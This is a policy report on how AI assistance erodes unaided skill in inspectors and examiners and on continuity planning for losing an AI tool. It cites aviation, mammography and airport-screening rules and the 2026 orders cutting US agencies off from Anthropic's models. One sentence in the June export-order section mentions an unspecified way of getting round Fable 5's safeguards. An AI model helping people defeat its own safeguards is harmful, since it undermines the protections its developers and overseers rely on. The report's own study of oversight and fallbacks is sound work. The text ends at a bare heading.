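*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) suggests that people who use AI improve less because they miss practice. Volunteers solved logic puzzles alone, then with the option of AI help, then alone again. Those who never asked for help improved substantially between the first and last phases. In the last phase they solved 3.86 items a minute, against 3.42 for people who had used the AI. Participants chose whether to use the AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. On average, AI users were 0.22 items a minute faster with help than they later were alone, so a manager can't judge unaided ability from assisted output.

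Longer studies have mostly involved learners. Liu and colleagues cite a trial by Bastani and others in which high school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse without it, although a version designed to work more like a tutor reduced the harm. They also cite Barcaui's study, in which undergraduates who did coursework with AI had lasting deficits. *Brainrot* describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin with 52 software engineers who were learning something new. Those with AI understood the material less well and were worse at debugging, and they did not work significantly faster. The evidence that AI hinders learning is therefore stronger than the evidence that it erodes what experienced people already know.

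### How quickly skills fade

In a 1971 study, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, stopped them from flying for four months and then tested them again. According to Casner and colleagues, well-learned control skills were surprisingly resistant to forgetting, but thinking skills had deteriorated significantly. The vulnerable skills were recalling the steps of a procedure, keeping track of which steps remained, picturing the aircraft's position, doing mental arithmetic and recognising abnormal situations. More initial training protected the control skills, but thinking skills needed frequent practice however well the pilots had learned them.

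Four months is when people were tested, so the decline could have started much earlier. The Polish result, if it reflects a real loss, appeared within about three months of the software's arrival. By contrast, a 2011 article in the *British Journal of Anaesthesia* reported that people retained complex procedural skills for at least a year after a single session in a realistic simulator. These figures come from different tasks and measures, so an inspectorate can't use them to calculate a monthly rate of decay for planning. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* adds that meta-analyses of earlier technologies point against a general loss, and describes the evidence of deskilling from AI as consisting of one contested field study, the example of aviation and some small or correlational findings.

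### Inspectors, examiners and judges

None of these studies included inspectors, tax examiners or judges. The bail trial in Dane County compared a judge's decisions with and without a risk formula, but it was not designed to test whether the judge's unaided decisions got worse over time.

There is reason to expect examiners to lose some unaided skill, because examining a file is almost entirely noticing, planning and diagnosing, the skills that pilots lost most readily. An examiner has to remember what to check and what is still unchecked, sense when a figure is implausible, and compare it with another source. Some of Casner's pilots failed to make that kind of comparison even when the other instrument was in the same cockpit.

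The comparison with pilots is limited because a pilot whose computer handles navigation may do none of it for years, while most AI-assisted reviewers still read documents and make decisions. The skills that fade should therefore depend on which part of the work the tool takes over. If an algorithm always chooses which firms to visit, for example, inspectors may stay good at inspecting warehouses but forget how to decide which ones need a visit.

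*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes measuring the loss by introducing the tool to an organisation's teams in random order and tracking how well each team performs unaided on work where the right answer is known or researchers have planted errors. For example, an inspectorate with 12 teams could give the tool to three more teams at the start of each quarter and test all 12 without it at the end. After three quarters, three teams would have used the tool for nine months and three would not have used it at all. A general change in cases or staff would affect both groups, so it would not be mistaken for a loss of skill. The paper also suggests randomly giving some teams extra training to find out whether it replaces the lost practice.

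After the fourth quarter every team would have the tool, leaving no comparison group. A body that has already given everyone the tool can still compare unaided results over time. This is cheaper, but it will face the same arguments about effort and changing cases as the Polish study.

The tests also need to be fairly large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 70% in the share of planted violations found, a body would need about 290 planted violations before the tool arrives and 290 after, even if reviewers' results were independent. One reviewer's score on 20 planted violations has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, so an office can detect a loss of skill across its staff well before it can tell which reviewers have lost it.

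## Practice rules that keep unaided skill

An oversight body can test whether its examiners have lost some unaided skill, but only practice will prevent the loss. Aviation regulators have spent more than a decade working out how to make people practise tasks that a machine usually does for them. Naval academies, breast-screening programmes and airport security have dealt with parts of the same problem.

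### Hand flying in American and European rules

*Manual Flight Operations* (2013), a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) safety alert to airlines, reported an increase in manual handling errors. It warned that pilots who always use the autopilot and automatic throttle could become slower to recover an aircraft in trouble. It encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when the workload is low. It added that on flights with extra pilots aboard, some of them may get little practice.

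In a second, more detailed alert, *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017), the FAA recommended that airlines encourage pilots to fly whole departures and arrivals by hand at least periodically, and potentially entire flights. It said the captain should decide when, based on the weather, the traffic, the time of day and the crew's experience. The FAA also wants pilots to practise with different combinations of aids, such as the guidance display on and the autopilot off, or everything off. This is sensible because pilots in the simulator study by Casner and colleagues, which the FAA lists as related guidance, did some of their worst hand flying with part of the automation still on.

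Both alerts are only recommendations, as is *Flightpath Management* (2022), an FAA advisory circular whose contents "do not have the force and effect of law". The FAA advises airlines to make every pilot responsible for being fully capable of flying by hand, and to plan how pilots will regain their skills after short and long absences. It also warns that pilots know many of the required hand-flown exercises too well for the results to show their underlying skill. As an alternative, it suggests an approach by eye from 20 miles out, without a guidance display, automatic throttle or help from air traffic control.

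Airline pilots must do some hand flying, but the main requirement applies in a simulator. Under the federal regulation in eCFR's *Pilots*, as it stood in July 2026, they must fly by hand every 24 months in slow flight, with unreliable airspeed readings, and through an instrument departure and arrival. In the same period, they must also practise recovering from full stalls and from upsets, in which the aircraft has left its normal range of flight. They must practise recovering from a bounced landing every 36 months. An airline that can't get enough simulator time may ask to train its pilots another way, but any permission lasts at most 12 months.

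The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also relies on recommendations for everyday flying. In April 2013 it published a bulletin, *Manual Flight Training and Operations*, reminding airlines and national authorities that manual flying matters in recurrent simulator training and, where appropriate, in flight. EASA (2025) issued a revised version in June. Both versions carry the notice "Recommendations are not mandatory." Binding rules in the United States and Europe normally require three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days, but they don't set minimum hours of hand flying.

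The compulsory simulator exercises are infrequent. In the 1971 experiment, pilots' thinking skills had faded after four months, and the American interval between exercises is six times that long. Pilots do fly between simulator sessions, but mostly with the automation on.

### What the FAA knew about pilots' practice

In *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), the inspector general of the US Department of Transportation concluded that the FAA had no way to determine how often pilots used manual flying skills. Senior FAA officials estimated that airline pilots used automation 90% of the time, but admitted that nobody had done an industry-wide analysis to confirm it.

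The auditors picked nine of 81 airlines at random and visited them. Only two had analysed data on how much their pilots used the autopilot. Two discouraged hand flying under normal conditions. One of these told pilots to use the highest level of automation and to fly by hand only in "low-threat" environments. Its senior managers said their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in such environments. The policy appeared to follow the FAA's 2013 advice, so an inspector who read only the manual would have found little wrong with it.

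Training did not close the gap. None of the nine airlines' initial simulator programmes specified how much time pilots had to spend on manual flying. One pilot who was an FAA-authorised evaluator said that most pilots "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" during a graded test, to reduce the chance of a mistake. If a test allows people to use a tool, it will tend to measure how well they use it.

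The inspector general recommended that the FAA develop standards for judging whether pilots get enough training opportunities to develop, maintain and demonstrate manual skills. The FAA agreed and pointed to the new simulator exercises, which it had adopted in 2013 but did not require airlines to provide until 2019. The auditors left the recommendation open because the FAA had not explained how it knew the exercises would be enough.

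The second safety alert followed in 2017. In October 2020 the FAA announced a one-time survey that would ask airline managers how they had incorporated the alert's recommendations. Such a survey can show what policies airlines have, but not how much their pilots fly by hand. In its 2022 circular, the FAA advises airlines to check their policies against flight data, test results and surveys of pilots. The DOT Office of Inspector General found in a later audit that countries' requirements on the use of cockpit automation varied.

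An oversight body can avoid this problem more easily than an airline regulator can, because its case-management system can record, for every file, whether the examiner had an AI tool open. If managers start recording this when the tool is introduced, they will know from the first month who is getting unaided practice.

### Sextants at the Naval Academy

The US Naval Academy ended its course in celestial navigation in 1998. With a sextant, an accurate clock and printed tables, a navigator can work out a ship's position from the height of the sun or stars above the horizon. The method is laborious, and a satellite receiver gives a far more accurate answer at once. In the 2015–16 academic year, the academy brought back brief instruction in the method, though not the old course, because an enemy might jam or corrupt satellite signals.

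The US Merchant Marine Academy, which trains officers for commercial ships, never stopped teaching celestial navigation, because its students needed it to pass the Coast Guard's licensing examination. Both academies had satellite navigation and crowded timetables, but only the Naval Academy could drop the subject on its own authority. Similarly, an inspectorate's managers can cancel a practice rule they adopted themselves. A rule set in legislation or enforced by an outside examiner is harder to drop.

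The Navy also has a computer program called STELLA, which calculates a position from sextant readings. It works without satellites but needs a working computer. That may be a reasonable compromise, since losing satellite signals is more likely than losing every computer on board. Oversight bodies similarly have to decide which tools to allow in unaided work. An examiner who has a spreadsheet but no AI summaries still has to read the file and notice what is wrong with it, which is the part of the job most at risk.

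### Minimum volumes for reading mammograms

Doctors who read mammograms must meet the kind of numerical quota that the FAA has avoided. US federal regulations require a qualified doctor to interpret at least 960 examinations every 24 months. Before resuming unsupervised work, those who fall short must read 240 examinations under direct supervision, or as many as it takes to bring their total for the previous 24 months up to 960, whichever is less. The British screening programme has set a minimum of 5,000 a year, more than ten times the American rate.

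A difference that large suggests that neither quota is based on a precise measurement of how much practice a reader needs. Both also count examinations read with software help, so a radiologist who never reads a scan unaided can meet them.

AI may also make the quotas harder to meet. If a reader's caseload fell by 44.2%, as the total workload did in the MASAI trial, 5,000 readings a year would become about 2,790. Programmes would then have to lower the minimum, employ fewer readers or give readers extra practice cases. An inspectorate whose AI clears most files will face the same choice, and its examiners may lose the easy cases they learn from to recognise a normal file.

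### Planted images at airport checkpoints

Airports test security screeners without warning, using software called threat image projection. It inserts the image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. If the screener flags it, the software displays a message saying the image was artificial. If the screener misses it, the software records the miss and notifies the screener. Managers get a detection rate from ordinary shifts, and screeners regularly practice spotting objects they might otherwise never see in their careers.

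This practice matters because people searching for a target miss it more often when it is rare. The same probably applies to an examiner who reads hundreds of clean files in a row. But the images come from a library, so screeners may learn to recognise old ones, and they get no practice with threats that nobody has thought to include.

American law also bars a screener who fails an operational test from performing the function tested until they complete remedial training. The mammography rule is similar in that both take away the right to work alone and specify how to get it back.

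### How inspectors requalify now

Qualification rules for inspectors concentrate on entry to the job. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires its reactor inspectors to complete staged study, on-the-job activities and an oral board before they inspect independently. Drug investigators at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also progress through courses and supervised inspections. The FDA publishes voluntary standards for state and local food regulators, under which a new inspector completes 25 inspections with a trainer and 25 independent ones. After that, the standards' main recurring requirement is 20 hours of continuing education every three years.

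Completing a course does not show whether an experienced inspector can still reach a sound finding without AI. The requirements for staying qualified were written when nearly all inspection was unaided, so their drafters had little reason to require unaided work. An inspector who lets an AI system prepare every file could probably stay qualified for decades.

Existing rules also depend on managers to enforce them. In 2019 an internal investigation confirmed that FAA managers had known since July 2018 that 16 of the agency's operations inspectors had not met their training requirements, and that the managers had not dealt with the problem adequately. The investigators recommended that inspectors without the required training stop work on type ratings, which qualify pilots to fly particular aircraft, and the FAA's acting head agreed.

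### A rule for examiners

The following rule is for a hypothetical inspectorate with 200 examiners who work mainly from files. The numbers are starting values.

1. Every examiner decides two real files a month without AI, or 24 a year. The case system blocks the AI tools for those files, and a random draw picks them.
2. Every examiner also receives two files a year that contain a planted violation. The files look like the others, and staff remove them before anyone contacts a firm.
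3. Once a year every examiner takes a supervised test without AI, made up of 30 short exercises. Twenty contain a violation and ten are clean. To pass, an examiner must find at least 13 of the violations and wrongly report no more than three of the clean exercises.
4. An examiner who fails takes a different test within a month. After a second failure, a qualified colleague must countersign the examiner's findings until the examiner passes.
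5. An examiner who has done no unaided work for three months decides the next three unaided files under supervision.

The hidden files measure the performance of the office as a whole, while the annual test measures each examiner's. Two planted violations a year are too few to assess one examiner, but 200 examiners will together receive 400, which is more than the about 290 a year needed to detect a ten-percentage-point fall in the share found.

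The inspectorate can't test individual examiners by planting more violations. If one real file in ten contains a violation, an examiner's 24 unaided files will include two or three. Adding 20 files with planted violations would bring the total to about 22 in 44, and examiners would soon notice that half of their unaided files contained violations. They would then search those files harder than usual, so the results would overstate their usual performance. An announced test also makes examiners search harder, but everyone knows that it measures their best performance.

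The pass mark depends on how many violations the test contains. The table compares an examiner who normally finds 80% of violations with one who finds 50%, assuming the exercises are independent.

| Violations in the test | Pass mark | Chance that the 80% examiner fails | Chance that the 50% examiner passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 6% | 50% |
| 10 | 6 | 3% | 38% |
| 20 | 13 | 3% | 13% |
| 40 | 27 | 2% | 2% |

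With five violations in the test, half of the weak examiners would pass. With 20, few would, though an examiner who finds 60% of violations would still have a 42% chance of passing. A test with 40 would be better but would take twice as long to write and complete.

The test includes clean exercises because an examiner who reported a violation every time would otherwise get full marks. An examiner who wrongly reports one clean file in ten has about a 1% chance of exceeding the limit of three false reports. Together with the 3% in the table, this means about nine of 200 competent examiners would fail the first test each year by chance. The second test reduces that number to less than one. An examiner who finds only half of the violations would fail both tests about three-quarters of the time.

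The inspectorate should set the pass mark from scores its examiners achieved before they began using AI. If it instead fails the bottom 5% each year, it will miss a decline that affects everybody. It should also change the exercises often and include some that combine unfamiliar problems. Advocates of "competency-based" pilot training similarly argue against fixed lists of manoeuvres, because pilots can't train for every possible failure. Instructors using that approach grade observable behaviour in nine areas, including manual control of the flight path, according to FlightGlobal's *FAA to study ‘competency-based’ pilot training methods*. The FAA supports the principles but has not fully endorsed the method. Markers could also grade examiners' behaviour, for example by checking whether they compared a doubtful figure with a second document.

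Inspectors who work mostly on site need a different test, since nobody can plant a blocked fire exit in a working factory. A second inspector could visit the same site on the same day and record findings separately. Either list could be wrong, so a third person would have to settle the differences, and violations that both inspectors missed would remain unknown. Training sites with known faults avoid these problems, but inspectors know they are being tested.

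The penalty for a bad test should be firm enough that people take the practice seriously, but not so severe that they cheat. Having a colleague countersign a weak examiner's work keeps the examiner working and gives them someone to learn from. Dismissal after one bad test would encourage people to consult an AI tool on their own phones, as some ICML reviewers probably did with far less at stake.

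The rules should have consequences for managers too. If the whole office's score on planted violations drops by ten percentage points, the likely cause is how the inspectorate has organised the work, and a rule that punishes only examiners would shift the blame to them. The inspectorate could commit in advance to doubling the unaided files in the next quarter and giving the AI no new tasks until the score recovers. Any exemption for a busy office should expire on a fixed date, as permission to depart from the simulator rule does.

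### How much practice is enough

The evidence doesn't support 24 unaided files a year over 12 or 48. The FAA advises airlines to avoid quotas for manual flying, such as 10 hours a month, unless they have scientific evidence for them. In 2022 it repeated the advice and specified that the evidence should be "validated". With a quota, examiners may also rush their unaided files in December, or reach the number without ever practising the difficult parts of the job.

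Leaving practice to judgement also has a poor record. Two of the nine airlines in the inspector general's sample discouraged hand flying in normal conditions, even though the FAA encouraged it. The FAA has a good reason to let captains decide, because hand flying in bad weather or heavy traffic may put passengers at risk. An examiner, by contrast, can usually return an urgent or dangerous file to the assisted queue and take another. A provisional quota therefore seems better for an inspectorate, provided that it records which files examiners return, since they could otherwise use returns to avoid the hard ones.

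Research on fading skills suggests that thinking skills can fade within months and that recent practice matters more than long experience. This favours monthly practice over one intensive week a year, but the research doesn't show how well two files a month would work.

A possible drawback of monthly practice is that examiners may do worse unaided in the middle of assisted work, as the Polish endoscopists perhaps did. If so, six files over three consecutive days each quarter might exercise the skill better than two files on one day each month. Both schedules total 24 files a year, so an inspectorate could assign them at random and compare the test scores.

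It could test the quantity in the same way. Suppose that 100 examiners decide 12 unaided files a year and the other 100 decide 48, with chance determining who does which. Suppose also that examiners' true abilities vary with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and that the average examiner finds 75% of the 20 violations in the annual test. The smallest difference between the groups that the inspectorate would have an 80% chance of detecting is:

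2.8 × √(2 × (0.10² + 0.75 × 0.25 / 20) / 100) ≈ 5.5 percentage points

The first term inside the brackets comes from differences between examiners, and the second from chance variation in scores on a short test. The factor of 2.8 combines the usual 5% significance level with the 80% chance of detection. Scores from the year before the experiment would make the comparison more precise if abilities are fairly stable, because changes in scores would then vary less between examiners than the scores themselves.

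If the group with 48 files does better by more than that, 12 files are too few. If the scores are close, the inspectorate can't yet conclude that 12 are enough, because a year may be too short for skill loss to appear among people who learned the job before the AI arrived. Recruits are more informative, but an inspectorate that hires 20 a year would need several years of them to get a clear answer, and by then it would have trained them all under a rule it had to guess.

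## Working without the AI when it becomes unavailable

When the AI is unavailable, examiners who can decide cases unaided still need to be able to open the files and know which cases to take first. A continuity plan, which sets out how to keep essential functions going during a disruption, should settle both in advance. Many public bodies have such plans for fires, storms and network failures. In 2026, two US government orders cut customers off from AI models within hours or days, and the first affected the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

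### Five ways to lose the tool

| How the body loses its AI | Usual warning | What a second model can do |
|---|---|---|
| Outage at the supplier | None | Take over, if it runs on different servers |
| Cyberattack on the body's own network | None | Very little, because the files are out of reach too |
| Supplier withdraws the model | Often months | Take over after testing |
| Government order | Hours to months | Take over, unless the order covers it too |
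| The body stops trusting the tool | Depends on how it finds the fault | Little, until staff have checked it for the same fault |

A contract with a second supplier helps protect an oversight body against losing the first, but it does much less for a body that has stopped trusting its tool. Suppose an inspectorate discovers that its AI has been clearing firms that falsify maintenance logs. Another company's model may clear them too, since the leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested made many of the same errors. To find out, the inspectorate needs people who can judge the logs themselves. It also has to decide what to do about the firms the AI has already cleared, and it can't rely on a new model to determine which of those decisions were sound.

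When Amsterdam dropped its welfare model in 2023, the loss was easy to handle because the pilot had lasted about three months. The city's caseworkers had had little time to forget how to screen applications.

### The order against Anthropic

Early in 2026 the Department of Defense wanted Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, to remove terms that restricted military use of Claude. Anthropic refused, citing concerns about mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February President Donald Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must "immediately cease" using Anthropic's technology. Agencies that already relied on it would have six months to phase it out, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash*.

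The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the FDA's parent department, had given Claude to all its staff in December. It told them on the Friday that it would disable the tool, and on Monday 2 March it emailed them that they could no longer log in. The email, which NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic’s Claude* quotes, directed staff to move their work to another approved tool. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini remained available, a department spokesperson confirmed to Axios (2026).

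HHS also told its divisions' technology chiefs to begin contingency planning, according to FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting*. They were to identify what depended on Claude and look for alternatives, but not change anything yet. The department therefore began listing its dependencies after it had switched off the main tool.

The effects of losing Claude varied with how much each agency had built on it. The Treasury said about 100 of its engineers had used Claude for coding and had moved to other products easily. The Office of Personnel Management was still trying it out and expected no disruption. NASA had based one chatbot on Claude and planned another, and it was unclear whether either had a replacement ready.

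Few agencies could have quickly looked up where they relied on Claude. FedScoop reviewed the AI inventories of 20 agencies and found that about half mentioned Claude or Anthropic, which almost certainly undercounts the agencies using it. The Treasury's inventory did not mention Claude. The Department of Veterans Affairs used Claude in a cybersecurity centre through a product from another company, Andesite AI, which accessed it through Amazon's cloud. A search of the department's contracts for Anthropic's name might have missed this use.

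The State Department was better prepared. Thousands of its staff use StateChat, an internal chatbot for summaries, drafting and translation, which the department had built to run on several models. A person familiar with the system told FedScoop that the order had vindicated this choice. But the replacement was OpenAI's GPT-4.1, an older model, according to The Decoder's *Federal AI shakeup*, which cites Reuters. The State Department isn't an oversight body, but an inspectorate with a similar arrangement would face the same problem. Its staff would still have an assistant, but they wouldn't know how much more the backup missed unless they had already tested it on the inspectorate's own files.

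On 27 August, federal judge Rita Lin ruled that the government's attempts to punish and ban Anthropic were unlawful, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). She had already blocked the measures while the case was in progress. The Federal Communications Commission placed orders for Claude in May and again in July. But in early September a senior Pentagon official insisted that Anthropic was still a "designated supply chain risk", a label that also rests on a second law and is the subject of a separate case, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026). A body that loses a tool by government order may get it back, though perhaps only after it has rebuilt its work around something else.

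### What the FDA's Elsa ran on

The FDA launched Elsa, an AI assistant for its reviewers and investigators, in June 2025. It ran in Amazon's secure cloud for government data, according to Axios' *FDA launches agencywide AI tool* (2025). An FDA official told Regulatory Focus (2025) that Elsa was based on Claude, and a Stat report cited in Fierce Biotech's *HHS bans Claude AI tool as Trump seeks full government blacklisting* said the same. By December, more than 70% of staff used Elsa voluntarily, according to the FDA's own data, though that figure doesn't show how much of their work depended on it.

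Elsa kept running when HHS cut off Claude. An FDA employee told NOTUS that Claude was still available in Elsa that day. According to a banner on an internal website for staff, Gemini was already in Elsa too and would become its primary model. The employee doubted that Gemini could replace Claude for serious scientific work. The agency had spent a year training reviewers to write prompts, and the employee feared that the change would undo 18 months of effort.

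*FDA's Elsa AI Switches From Claude To Gemini* (Chew and Yang, 2026) explains why changing Elsa's language model took extra work. Elsa searches the FDA's document stores for passages relevant to a reviewer's question, then gives them to the model along with instructions that developers have written in advance. The developers had adjusted the search and the instructions to suit Claude, so they had to rework and retest both for Gemini. If reviewers used Claude for one part of an application and Gemini for another, the official record might contain inconsistent analyses, which a company could use to challenge the decision in court.

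Chew and Yang work for a law firm and its consulting arm, and their column advises companies that submit applications to the FDA. Two weeks after the order, they claimed that some of the risks were already materialising but gave no example. The agency gave outsiders little information for judging the change. Deloitte, the consulting firm that built Elsa, had spent more than 18 months on the first version, and in late March there was little public information about testing plans for the new one, according to Clinical Leader (2026).

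On 6 May the FDA (2026) announced Elsa 4.0, which runs in Google's cloud. The announcement does not name the model, but Athni (2026), in *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review*, reports that the agency had moved from Claude to Gemini. Athni says the first version of Elsa also ran in Google's cloud, but Axios reported a different host on launch day. Axios is probably the better source on this point because it used details the FDA had supplied. If Axios is right, the FDA changed both Elsa's model and its host in less than a year. The new version came less than ten weeks after the president's order.

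### How deeply Elsa is embedded

The May release also made Elsa harder to do without. The FDA merged more than 40 separate sources of applications and other data into one platform, called HALO, and began connecting Elsa to it. Staff used to bring documents to Elsa, but the agency's chief AI officer, Jeremy Walsh, said that now "Elsa sits on top of our data". He expected Elsa to become the main way into the FDA's systems soon.

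In March, a reviewer who lost access to Elsa could still have collected the documents by hand from the old systems. A reviewer who loses access now may also lose the usual way of finding the documents, unless HALO has an ordinary search page that works without Elsa. An AI-free fallback at the FDA depends on that page existing and on staff knowing how to use it. Athni also warns that a retrieval error can spread through the whole review when everyone draws on one platform, and that reviewers may gradually lose the ability to assess the original evidence.

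FDA officials described the agency's uses of AI at a conference that the law firm Skadden summarised in May. The agency uses it to black out confidential passages in documents it releases to the public, to analyse data before and after inspections, and for some warning letters about drug promotion. It also has an automated system called REN Bench that tests language models against the agency's own data. REN Bench is the right kind of tool for checking a replacement model, but it covers only tasks for which the agency already has good answers.

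AI also picks low-risk sites as candidates for one-day inspections, according to Sidley's *FDA's Elsa at Eleven Months*. The FDA had completed more than 40 of these by May. The criteria reportedly include the type of product and the site's inspection history, which staff could check by hand if the AI were unavailable. In November the agency described its staff as using AI in an "assistive capacity" for reviews, inspections and investigations, according to Keller and Heckman's *FDA Publishes Update on Use of "Super Intelligence" in Human Foods Program* (2026). The title uses "super intelligence" because a September executive order requires agencies to write that instead of "artificial intelligence".

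### Whether the switch delayed reviews

Coverage of the switch predicted slower or less reliable reviews but did not identify any review that the switch had delayed. Fierce Biotech wrote that losing Claude could hinder the FDA's efforts to speed up drug reviews, and it had received no answer from HHS about the effect on the agency's workflow. The lack of reported delays is weak evidence that nothing went wrong, because a company whose review takes a month longer than expected cannot know whether its reviewer was struggling with a new model.

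The FDA also had larger problems at the time. It had lost about 3,500 staff in 2025 and was still understaffed in November 2026, according to BioSpace's *CBER, CDER directors work to right the ship*. *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the shortage was affecting the companies the agency regulates. The agency's leaders also kept changing. Separating the effect of the model change from the effects of staffing and leadership changes would require records of how long comparable reviews took with Claude, with Gemini and with neither.

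The case is best read as a test of switching from one AI model to another. The FDA already had a second model inside its tool, kept the first one running for a while, and never had to work without AI. A body with one supplier and no grace period would have learned much more about its fallback, but with more harm to the public.

### The export-control order of June 2026

The second order came with a few hours' notice. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a government directive that barred all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees, from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic decided that it could comply only by disabling both models for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It understood that the government was worried about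 a way of getting round Fable 5's safeguards, and disagreed that this justified a recall.

Customers could still use Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, according to Fortune (2026). The suspension lasted 18 days. Anthropic said on 30 June that the government had lifted the restrictions, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions*.

None of these accounts names a regulator, court, auditor or inspectorate that lost a tool. FedScoop links to a New York Times report of 23 June about the National Security Agency losing access to an Anthropic tool, but that agency gathers intelligence and isn't an oversight body in the sense used here. The two models were also new, and public bodies tend to adopt new models slowly. NASA's inventory for 2025 still listed Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024.

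An oversight body that had adopted Fable 5 could have gone back to Opus 4.8 the same evening if it had kept its old settings. The order matters more as a warning to bodies outside the United States, such as a European tax authority or an Australian safety inspectorate. They could lose an American model because of a decision in Washington that they had no part in, and a second American supplier might fall under the same order.

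### Courts that went back to paper

Courts have had to work without their computers more often than without AI. After finding on 12 October 2023 that attackers had broken into its network, the Kansas court system shut down the systems that most of the state's courts used to manage cases and receive documents. The courts stayed open. Lawyers filed on paper or by fax, clerks kept the filings in folders, and the state's Supreme Court extended deadlines for documents that people could not file electronically. The public could no longer look up cases online.

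The case-management system began to come back in mid-December, after about two months offline. Clerks then had to enter the paper that had built up while new filings kept arriving. Johnson County, the state's most populous, carried on throughout because it still ran its own system.

In August 2025, the US federal courts acknowledged escalating cyberattacks on the system lawyers use to file documents in federal cases. The system stayed up, but the courts could no longer assume that sealed documents in it were safe, so several district courts ordered lawyers to file them on paper. The federal courts had taken a similar step in January 2021, after the SolarWinds hack, in which attackers got into many government networks through a software update.

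That fallback was for a tool that still worked but that people no longer trusted. The courts kept electronic filing for ordinary documents and moved only the most sensitive ones to paper, which a small staff could handle. An inspectorate that discovers a weakness in its AI could similarly withdraw it first from the cases where a mistake would do the most harm.

Neither precedent shows that people can judge a case without AI's help. The Kansas clerks lost their means of storing and sending documents, which paper can replace well, and judges had never stopped reading the documents themselves. An examiner who has relied on summaries for years would have to relearn how to assess a case from the documents, as well as recover the file.

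### What continuity rules require

Continuity directives from the Federal Emergency Management Agency require US federal agencies to plan for disruptions. Under the 2017 edition of Federal Continuity Directive 1, an agency must identify its essential functions, be able to perform them within 12 hours of activating its plan, sustain them for at least 30 days or until normal operations resume, and hold regular exercises. The directive has no provision about AI and covers only the functions that an agency has classed as essential. Much ordinary casework, such as routine tax examinations, could reasonably fall outside that class, although a long interruption would still do damage.

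The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards for federal agencies, published its *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems* in 2010. Under the guide, an agency first works out how long each process could be down before the harm became unacceptable, which NIST calls the maximum tolerable downtime. It then chooses a way to recover within that time. Doing the work by hand is one option, but the guide describes it as typically acceptable only for short disruptions. The guide predates current AI tools and does not cover them.

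NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (2023) recommends contingency processes for failures in high-risk AI systems supplied by third parties, and ways of deactivating a system whose results are not what its users intended. It doesn't specify how many people should be able to do the work after a system fails or is deactivated.

The European Union has the most detailed rules on leaving a supplier. Since January 2025, its Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to have exit plans for outside technology services that support critical functions, including AI tools bought as such services. A firm must identify alternatives, plan how to move its data and services to another supplier or back in-house, and test the plan. But the Act does not bind the authorities that supervise these firms, so it does not require an exit plan from a supervisor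 that uses an outside AI model to read banks' reports.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to covering a loss of trust. Organisations, including public authorities, must suspend their use of a high-risk AI system if they have reason to think it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act does not require them to show beforehand that they could manage without the system, so an authority with no fallback will be under pressure to judge the risk tolerable.

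### The backlog after a four-week loss

Suppose an oversight body has 100 reviewers. Each finishes 10 cases a week with AI and 5 without it, and 900 new cases arrive every week. The two-to-one ratio is plausible because, according to Skadden, FDA officials said that staff used to spend about half their time gathering information for a review. A tool that removed that work entirely would double a reviewer's output.

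With the AI, the office can finish 1,000 cases a week, which is 100 more than it receives. Without it, the office finishes 500 and falls behind by 400 a week. After four weeks 1,600 cases are waiting. When the AI comes back, the office has only its spare capacity of 100 cases a week to work them off, so the backlog takes 16 weeks to clear. In general:

weeks to clear = weeks lost × (arrivals − weekly output without AI) / (weekly output with AI − arrivals)

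Here that is 4 × (900 − 500) / (1,000 − 900) = 16. Every week without the AI costs four weeks of catching up. The result is very sensitive to the number of staff:

| Reviewers | Weekly output with AI | Backlog after four weeks without it | Weeks to clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 1,100 | 1,400 | 7 |
| 105 | 1,050 | 1,500 | 10 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1,600 | 16 |
| 95 | 950 | 1,700 | 34 |
| 90 | 900 | 1,800 | Never |

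With 90 reviewers, the office keeps up as long as the AI works, and its weekly figures look normal. But it has no spare capacity, so any backlog, such as one from an AI outage, is permanent unless the office hires, pays for overtime or drops cases. Any office that uses AI to run with as few people as possible has the same problem.

The formula also gives the maximum tolerable downtime required by NIST's guide. If the managers of the 100-person office would accept a backlog that takes eight weeks to clear, their maximum is two weeks without the AI. The backlog from a 30-day outage, the period in the federal directive, would take about 17 weeks to clear.

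A weaker replacement model helps a good deal with the volume. If reviewers could finish 8 cases a week with it, the office would fall behind by only 100 a week, leaving a backlog of 400 after four weeks that would clear in four more. This is a strong reason to keep a tested second model ready, provided the office didn't stop using the first because it no longer trusted it.

The sum leaves out the time needed to enter the paper decisions afterwards, as the clerks in Kansas had to do with their filings. If staff decided 2,000 cases on paper during the four weeks and each takes half an hour to enter, that is 1,000 hours, or 25 weeks of one person's time. If reviewers do the data entry, they will finish 250 fewer cases, which adds two and a half weeks to the recovery.

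A loss of trust in the AI is worse than an outage, because the office may have no date for the AI's return and may also have to recheck decisions the AI has already influenced. Handling 900 cases a week unaided would take 180 reviewers. Redoing twelve weeks of past decisions by hand, or 10,800 cases, would take 100 reviewers more than 21 weeks if they did nothing else. The same reviewers could redo a random sample of 300 in three days, which would show which kinds of case to reopen first.

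### What triage has to decide

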